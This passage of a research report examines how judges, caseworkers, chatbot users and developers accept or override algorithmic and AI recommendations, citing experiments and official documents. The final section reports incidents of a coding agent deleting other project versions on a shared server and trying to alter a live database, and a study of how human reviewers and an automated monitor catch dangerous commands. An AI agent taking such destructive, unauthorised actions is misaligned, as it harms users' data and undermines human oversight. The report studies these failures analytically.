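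The evidence from Kentucky conflicts with the first conclusion, and the review doesn't include either Albright's study or Stevenson's study of the reform. A 15-point rise in lenient bail is more than a modest change in a judge's decisions, even if it has less effect on who stays in jail. The review does cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If 40% of people would otherwise have gone to jail, that would lower the share to about 30%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the studies don't show that it is small.

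Seeing the recommendation reduced the number of decisions that went against it by roughly a fifth in both Kentucky and Dane County, so the two results are closer than they look. In Kentucky, judges deciding alone would have gone against the new recommendation in 69% of the cases it covered. The recommendation and the newly compulsory risk levels together cut that by 15 percentage points, or 22%. In Dane County, the printouts cut the judge's disagreement by 19%.

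The results look so different because every recommendation in Kentucky was for leniency and most went against what judges had been doing, so the changes added up. In Dane County, some changes made bail stricter and others made it more lenient. Kentucky's judges agreed with the recommendation about 46% of the time after the reform, less often than Dane County's judge did, but the recommendation had a larger effect in Kentucky in percentage points. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool has little influence.

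The second conclusion is better supported. Over-reliance means following a recommendation when it is wrong and the judge could have known it. Albright measured how much judges changed their decisions, but didn't test whether the changes were improvements. If the legislature was right that Kentucky jailed too many harmless people, the reform corrected a mistake. In the city Angelova studied, judges lost accuracy mainly by departing from the algorithm's recommendations, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

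Still, the lack of evidence for over-reliance is only weak evidence that judges avoid it. None of the bail studies reports a simple catch rate, because nobody can tell whether a recommendation to detain was wrong when the defendant stayed in jail. The best evidence on plainly wrong recommendations comes from the study of miscalculated guidelines, in which judges followed the errors to some extent. The review lists that study as an example of anchoring among human judges but leaves it out of its assessment of how judges respond to decision aids.

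These results also have limited bearing on newer AI, because most of the tools are short checklists or simple statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. If we picked one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the tool would give the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who has read the police report and heard from the lawyers has good reason to doubt a tool with that record.

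She would have less reason to doubt a system that had read the same report and was usually right, and its errors would be harder for her to catch. Unlike a score from 1 to 6, it might also explain its recommendation in fluent prose. In the Dane County trial, one judge kept most decisions independent of a simple printout, but the trial didn't test how that judge, or a busier one with less information, would respond to a more persuasive system.

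## Caseworkers in immigration and employment offices

Judges in Kentucky could override a bail recommendation by writing "flight risk". Caseworkers in government offices usually have less authority than judges and more files. Their software also often makes rejecting a recommendation slightly more work than accepting it.

Suppose a caseworker minds making a wrong decision as much as ten minutes of extra work, whether she accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one. If accepting and rejecting take the same time, she should reject any recommendation she thinks is probably wrong. Now suppose rejecting takes two minutes longer. If the chance that the recommendation is wrong is p, accepting it is as bad for her, on average, as 10p minutes of work, and rejecting it is as bad as 10(1 − p) + 2 minutes, so she rejects only when p is above 60%. If a mistake bothers her only as much as three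 minutes of work, the threshold rises to 83%. If it bothers her less than two minutes of work would, she accepts every recommendation, even those she knows are wrong.

The extra work of rejecting a recommendation also gives her less reason to check. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, checking a file always reveals the mistake, and each mistake she accepts loses her ten minutes. Accepting without looking then loses her an average of one minute per case, so a check is worth up to a minute of her time. If rejecting takes two extra minutes, that falls to 48 seconds. A low error rate has a much larger effect. If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, a check would be worth at most six seconds, even if rejecting took no extra time.

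### An experiment on the effort of refusing

Beck and colleagues tested this on 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Every worker saw the same ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one at a time, and marked the figure shown with each table correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and scored only the last seven, of which four were wrong.

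The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. And half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones, which Beck and colleagues describe as a weak tendency to avoid work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so for these workers to be two points more accurate despite missing more errors, their rate of rejecting correct figures must have been lower by roughly five points or more. After adjusting for differences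 such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent, the researchers found no difference in accuracy.

An extra step can therefore discourage people from objecting, but it can also make them check their objection. A worker who thinks a figure is wrong and looks for the right one may discover that the AI's figure was correct. A caseworker who has to give a reason may realise that she doesn't have one. Equal accuracy is reassuring only if wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In an immigration office, a wrong acceptance could put someone in detention, while a wrong rejection might only delay the case.

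The other two variations, the bonus and the first three figures, had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many errors people accepted. Workers may already have been trying their hardest, or may have thought they had no chance of reaching the top 10%.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered survey questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason.

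Workers' understanding seems to have mattered most. They caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. No worker did the task without suggestions, so the experiment measures the effect of making suggestions harder to refuse, but not the influence of the suggestions themselves.

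### How the Home Office's IPIC tool works

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next step in enforcing immigration law against a particular person. The tool applies fixed rules to the department's records and does not use machine learning. Outsiders know about it largely from training manuals that the Home Office released, with many passages blacked out, after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group to the data protection regulator, describes six uses of IPIC, pieced together from these manuals and other documents.

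| Use | What IPIC recommends | Time to change an acceptance / a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing returns | Steps towards removal from the UK | 5 days / 20 days |
| People refused status under the EU Settlement Scheme | Blacked out; probably detention or removal | Until the next weekly batch, for both |
| Digital reporting | Moving a person on immigration bail to reporting digitally | 5 days / 20 days |
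| Reporting centres | Voluntary departure, emergency travel documents, or detention when the person reports | 5 days / 20 days |
| Tracing | An action, blacked out, against people who have absconded | 5 days / 20 days |
| Sanctions | Sharing a person's details with bodies such as the health service or the benefits department | Unclear |

A manager first sets up a group of caseworkers to handle one kind of action. In some uses the manager can filter the cases, for example by nationality or age, and the software ranks the recommendations by priority. A caseworker then opens a recommendation and sees information on the person's documents, family, vulnerability and any barriers to removal. Several manuals include instructions to check the department's main case databases too, but little guidance on how to weigh the findings.

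The caseworker can accept IPIC's recommendation, reject it or, in most uses, put it on hold. A case on hold stays there until someone decides, so the recommendation isn't a default. She must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, though in the manual for returns the explanation can be as little as choosing a reason from a menu, with an optional box for more detail. That manual also tells her to update other systems after a rejection so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

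In four of the six uses, the caseworker then has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that these features push officials towards accepting, especially when they face heavy backlogs. The time limits are weaker evidence of this than the explanations, because having longer to reconsider a rejection doesn't make rejecting any more work. The Home Office may want to act on accepted cases quickly.

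In the sanctions team, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases. Under their manual, they should tell the team that runs the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", but no threshold is disclosed. Such reports are useful because a run of rejections may mean that a rule is faulty, and according to the returns manual, the explanations exist to identify such faults. But caseworkers who know about the instruction may take it as a warning not to reject too often. Privacy International found no matching instruction about too many acceptances, even though these could be a sign that staff had stopped checking.

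### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

The Home Office set out its position in an earlier dispute over what it had to disclose. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that later received the complaint, recorded that position in its *Decision notice* (2024). The department said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action isn't appropriate. It also described IPIC as a way to choose which case to work on next, not to decide the outcome. Privacy International replies that a recommendation to detain someone when they report is more than a way of sorting files, because accepting it can lead to the detention.

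The Home Office added that clicking accept does not by itself affect the person, since staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. This weakens the argument about effort. Under the digital reporting manual, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation must then set the person up for digital reporting, which could easily take longer than picking a reason for rejection from a menu. To know whether accepting or rejecting is less work overall, we would have to time the whole task in each of the six uses, and nobody has published such timings.

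The regulator accepted the department's account and let it keep the remaining passages secret. But the decision was about freedom of information law, so the regulator didn't test how carefully caseworkers review recommendations or whether the tool complies with data protection law.

Privacy International filed its complaint on those questions on 18 August 2025. It argues, among other things, that caseworkers' review may be too superficial to count as meaningful human involvement under data protection law. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), Privacy International asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with IPIC and a second tool, or at least to comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's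 case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), lists no decision.

No acceptance rate for IPIC is public. The Home Office could probably calculate one, because managers can produce reports on all system activity over periods of up to six months. In its own evaluation, the Home Office noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, but the released summary gives no figure. Acceptance could have risen because the rules picked out more suitable cases or because staff looked at them less closely. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, so the Home Office may not have learned much from these reasons about what was wrong with its rules.

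### Tools that never recommend the lenient option

The complaint's second target, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, limited caseworkers in another way. It advised on people on immigration bail whom the Home Office was tracking by GPS. At each quarterly review, it could recommend keeping the person's ankle tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker that requires fingerprint scans several times a day, but it could never recommend ending the tracking.

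The checks on caseworkers' decisions were also uneven. A quality check could send a case back for amendment if the caseworker decided to move someone to the handheld device, but it produced only a feedback report if she kept the ankle tag. Keeping the tag was therefore safer for a caseworker who didn't want her work returned.

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, staff carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews. They ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of cases, or about 16. Privacy International takes this as evidence of superficial review. But the law requires the Home Office to monitor people who face deportation unless doing so would breach their rights or be impractical. Reviewers without the software might also have ended tracking very rarely, so the 0.9% doesn't show how much the tool affected their decisions.

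The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International points to a letter from May 2024 that mentions a support tool in one person's review. The date of that review is blacked out, so the letter doesn't prove the tool was still in use.

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains people for deportation, uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to score how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond. Officers make the final decision on release. In 2017 the agency removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and David Hausman found that release rates fell by about half.

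Officers could still release people after the change, but they could no longer point to a recommendation if a release went badly. The fall in releases therefore fits Albright's explanation for Kentucky, which was also about blame. But the government had also begun pressing for more detention that year, which would probably have reduced releases even if the software had stayed the same. Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release, so the officers' choices may not explain the whole fall.

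### What low override rates leave out

Polish employment offices recorded one of the lowest override rates of any such system. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on how close they seemed to finding work and how ready they were to take it, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. The profile depended partly on answers a clerk entered during an interview, and the clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases.

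With a rate this low, clerks probably corrected only a small share of the software's mistakes, unless it made almost none. But, as with Ada and Ben, the rate doesn't show how much the software influenced their decisions, which depends on the profiles they would have chosen without it. Older records don't contain such choices, because the offices introduced the three profiles together with the software.

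The rate can also miss some resistance. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have changed an interview answer, which would produce a new profile without an override. Similarly, a caseworker using IPIC could accept a recommendation but not enter the action in the main system, so the log would show agreement even though nothing would happen to the person.

Offices could learn more from fairly simple trials. They could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County court did, and compare those decisions with the rest. They could also measure the effect of the extra work by requiring a reason for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation in some randomly chosen teams, and for neither in others. If rejections rose when both answers took equal effort, the office would know that its software had been discouraging them. Reviewing those cases would show whether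 the extra rejections were right.

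## Chatbot answers and drafts

Unlike caseworkers' software, which gives short recommendations on questions the office has already defined, a chatbot replies to whatever people type, often before they have worked out what they want. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord is keeping her deposit and asks what to do. The reply opens with the view that the landlord is probably in the wrong. It then lists a formal letter, mediation and a court claim as options, and ends with a finished letter that threatens legal action. Every part of the reply can affect what she does, even though none of it is an order.

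When a tenant asks a chatbot about a problem with her landlord, she reads the chatbot's opening view before she has formed her own, so it may act as an anchor. The chatbot's list of options determines which ones she compares. If the list leaves out phoning the landlord, she may never think of it, and the chatbot's influence would not appear in any log, because she chose freely among the options she saw. The order may matter too, because Query Theory implies that the option people consider first has an advantage.

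The letter works much like a default. She chooses whether to send the landlord anything, but if she does, every sentence stays in unless she changes it. Changing a sentence takes effort, and Beck and colleagues found signs that people object less often when they have to supply the correction themselves.

### Answers to reasoning puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people use a chatbot's answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people answer 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

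In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while another 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they caught about 20% of the wrong ones.

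The 79.8% agreement rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers unaided. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, compared with 31.5% for people whose chatbot had the wrong answer. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, the whole 14.3-point drop came from the 52.8% of cases where people did so, which means a drop of about 27 points in those cases. So of every 80 wrong answers that people adopted, roughly 27 replaced a right answer, and the other 53 would have been wrong anyway.

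When the chatbot gave the right answer, people got 71.0% of the puzzles right. Averaged over the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong, they scored about 51%, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped slightly. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. It didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers, which suggests that few of them noticed the errors.

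Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Anyone used to ordinary chatbots also had good reason to expect a right answer to a simple puzzle. But checking an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes only a few seconds, so saving time is a weak reason to skip the check.

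One possible remedy is to have people answer before they see what the AI suggests. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about 33% of the time. This suggests much less deference than in the puzzle experiment, but the tasks are too different to conclude that answering first made the difference, and it didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds.

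In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also had to solve one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the chatbot that people adopted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers from the chatbot that people rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
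| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people caught the chatbot's errors, without making them reject good answers. The combination also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group scored about 19 points below its unaided score, and the unpaid group about 12 points below. The paid group's drop was larger, even though it rejected more errors, because its unaided score was higher. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people who use chatbots at home rarely learn straight away that an answer was wrong.

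### Suggestions while writing

Mistakes are harder to define when an AI helps someone express an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant ran on GPT-3, now a very old model. For one group, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and for another, that it is bad. Participants could ignore the suggestions, but almost all the arguments offered to each person supported one side.

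People who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured or criticised social media were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

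Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. The agreement rate exaggerated the chatbot's influence on the puzzles, but would have understated the influence here, because a writer can reject a suggested sentence and still make its argument in her own words.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, on topics such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants were unaware of the bias, and The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

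The assistant also shifted people's attitudes more than similar suggestions shown as plain text. The plain text would also have brought one side's arguments to mind, so some of the assistant's influence probably comes from people building its suggestions into their own writing. But attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, according to coverage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, so this can't be the whole explanation.

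Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't significantly reduce the shift. A writer who knows her assistant favours one side still can't tell which of her thoughts she would have had without it. The lawyers who saw a sentencing demand set by dice faced a similar difficulty.

These results don't show how far everyday writing assistants move opinions, because Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what such a tool could do. A change of mind isn't always harmful, since some participants may have met a good argument they hadn't considered. Still, it is worrying that whoever configures the assistant can choose the direction of the change, and that most users don't notice it.

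### Messages that people send as written

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications the applicant isn't confident in and leaves out what motivates her, and she sends it unchanged.

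A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. Another copy of Claude rated each conversation.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
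| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude for moral judgements in general | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases occurred in roughly 8% to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Where actions were at stake, Claude most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, and the user seemed to adopt it unchanged. Users usually asked for the script. The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations (about 1 in 5,600). In a group of about 50 such cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

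That is only about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions. The true share is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to the same conversation and report it. But the study doesn't show what people would have done without Claude. A person who sent a harsh message from a draft might have written a harsher one herself, and she also chose to ask for the draft.

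Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. This matters because developers use such ratings to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer, and found that selecting the replies it scored highest had little effect on how often answers were disempowering.

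The severity ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has four levels, so this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The study covers one chatbot, Claude, and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't track one person's growing reliance over several months. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of a change in Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves a rating.

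### Having to justify each decision

Home Office caseworkers must explain why they reject an AI recommendation, but not why they accept one. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested what happens when people have to explain both. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed an unsuitable structure.

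One group of students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and another also had to write a short reason for each decision. A third group could accept everything at once, as many commercial writing tools allow, and 20 of its 62 students did so. A technical fault prevented students in the third group from selecting several suggestions, so the main comparison is between the first two groups.

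| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 (31%) | 10 of 64 (16%) |

Students who had to give reasons caught 59% of the faulty suggestions, compared with 35% for those who didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall, they made the right decision on about 73% of suggestions, compared with 58% for students who didn't have to give reasons. Making people decide eight times instead of once seems to have had no effect by itself, since 31% still accepted everything, compared with 32% of those who could do so with one click.

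Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding". Of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine counterargument.

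Having to write reasons may have worked by slowing students down or by hinting that something was wrong. A hint alone should also have made them warier of sound suggestions, which didn't happen. The effect of extra time is harder to rule out, because among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who had to give reasons took a median of 297 seconds and those who didn't took 121, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion.

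Whether that time is well spent depends on how common errors are. If half the suggestions are flawed, people who write reasons catch about 12 more of the 50 errors in a hundred suggestions. This takes 37 extra minutes, or about 3 minutes per additional error. If only one suggestion in twenty were flawed, the same work would catch about 1.2 more errors, or one every half hour. This optimistically assumes that people stay as alert when errors are rare. Written reasons make more sense for a few important decisions than for every minor edit.

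### An assistant that made reviewers more accurate

Seeing an AI's answer first can also improve human review. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied American debt cases in which the person being sued never responds. The court can then rule for the company that bought the debt, so losing is the default in both the legal sense and this report's. Before the court rules, its staff must check that the company has met a list of legal requirements.

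Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County handle as many as 30,000 such requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. They found that the court should have refused 4% of the requests and reduced the sum in 10%, and that 32% contained errors the company should have corrected before the court ruled.

The assistant marks each requirement as satisfied or not, with an explanation and links to the evidence. In a test, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster.

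| Correct decisions | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
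| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The court results differ from those of the puzzle and writing experiments in large part because the court assistant gave better advice. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot wrong about half the time, and Tao and colleagues planted flaws in half of the suggestions. The court assistant was right on about 93% of requirements, so a student who accepted everything would have gained most of the benefit without using her own judgement. Letting students reject its answers added about one more point, which could be due to chance.

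Still, the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, while the unpaid puzzle solvers caught only a fifth. Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant to make its mistakes easy to catch. Before writing a recommendation, the software extracts quotations from the case file, searches for each one in the original documents, and discards any it can't find. A student can click on a citation and see the page it comes from, usually with the passage highlighted, which is much faster than searching 55 pages for a date. Most of the clear gains in accuracy and speed were on requirements that involved this kind of search.

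The puzzle chatbot also explained its answers, but an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations, while verifiable evidence reduced it. A citation helps when the reader can open the source and see whether it supports the claim, but one of Tao's flawed suggestions cited papers that didn't exist.

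People also need a reason to check an answer. Most people didn't check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, even though it is easier to verify than a debt. The law students, by contrast, had just been trained to look for defects and had a checklist of specific legal questions. Every student with the assistant saw its citations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of good recommendations.

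Citations can't show what the software has missed. The assistant retrieves either four or ten pages from the file for each question, and a reviewer who checks only the quoted line won't see a contradictory page elsewhere. Checking the chain of owners takes more reasoning than searching, and students found half of the six defects in it with or without the assistant. A citation also couldn't have helped the people who regretted their messages, because no document records what they wanted to say.

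The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, where conditions will be harder. Staff may rely more on the recommendations after months in which most are correct, and with four minutes per case, they may read the recommendation without opening the page behind it.

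## Approval requests from AI coding agents

A coding agent acts directly on the user's computer, whereas a chatbot's draft does nothing until someone sends it. Given a task such as "fix the checkout page", the agent reads the project's files, edits the code and runs commands, such as installing a package or starting the tests. It uses the result of each step to choose the next one and continues until the task seems finished.

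Most of these steps are harmless, and a developer can usually undo a bad edit using the project's saved history. But some commands can do damage much harder to undo, such as deleting shared data or sending a password somewhere it shouldn't go. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, once misread an instruction and deleted other versions of a project from a shared server. It has also tried to alter a live database.

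Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. If the user doesn't answer, the command doesn't run. This default prevents damage but also stops the work.

### Why users approve commands but reject plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. When Claude Code writes a plan and asks for approval before it starts, users reject the plan 39% of the time.

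Anthropic takes the 97% agreement rate as a sign that many people click without reading. But the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests users catch, and approving nearly all requests is right if nearly all are safe.

The gap between commands and plans is more informative and probably has several causes, one of which is how often developers are asked to approve each. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make them public. The agents took about 2 million steps and presented a plan for approval 2,966 times, or roughly once every 670 steps. Not every step needs permission, but more than 45% of the steps were commands, which need it most often.

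Plans are easier to judge than individual commands because the user knows what she wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, in which 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a poor approach. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. A plan shows the first two problems in ordinary language, whereas a user can spot a risky command only if she can work out what it would do.

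*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much clearer requests help. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke a limit the user had set. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send a file that had an ordinary name but was built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen.

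| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

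Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain in the last step, from a log to a stated consequence, could be due to chance. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people stayed equally alert, moving from the first screen to the last would take about 15 hours of extra reading for each additional unsafe request caught. That is worthwhile to prevent the deletion of a company's records, but not of a temporary file.

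The stakes of a plan are also more obvious. It may determine hours of work, and it is easy to change before the work begins. A single command usually matters much less, although an occasional dangerous one can matter more than any plan.

People can reject a plan simply to ask for a better one, and plans may be unsatisfactory far more often than commands are dangerous, so the 39% also doesn't measure how well people spot danger. The logs do suggest that people pay attention when shown a plan. Presenting a plan made up 0.1% of the agents' steps but was the last step in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. None of these studies varied frequency, clarity and stakes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

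### One dangerous command among many requests

To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

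The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which another AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed 6 that the testers stopped. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
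| **Check stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That catch rate is about 0.6 percentage points higher than with the check alone and 76 points higher than with testers alone.

The testers also stopped only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Perhaps the commands that the check missed looked less alarming to people too. Human review adds little if people miss the same commands as the check.

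Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who approved things quickly from the start.

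Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and gains if customers can leave the agent running for longer. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users. They weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a destructive command in the test environment would do no real harm. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for a developer protecting her own company's database, though the study can't show by how much.

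The 89% is also incomplete without a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work. The check also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions. The sample is small, but 17% is a better guide to ordinary work than the 11% missed in the tester study, because these actions were not invented for a test.

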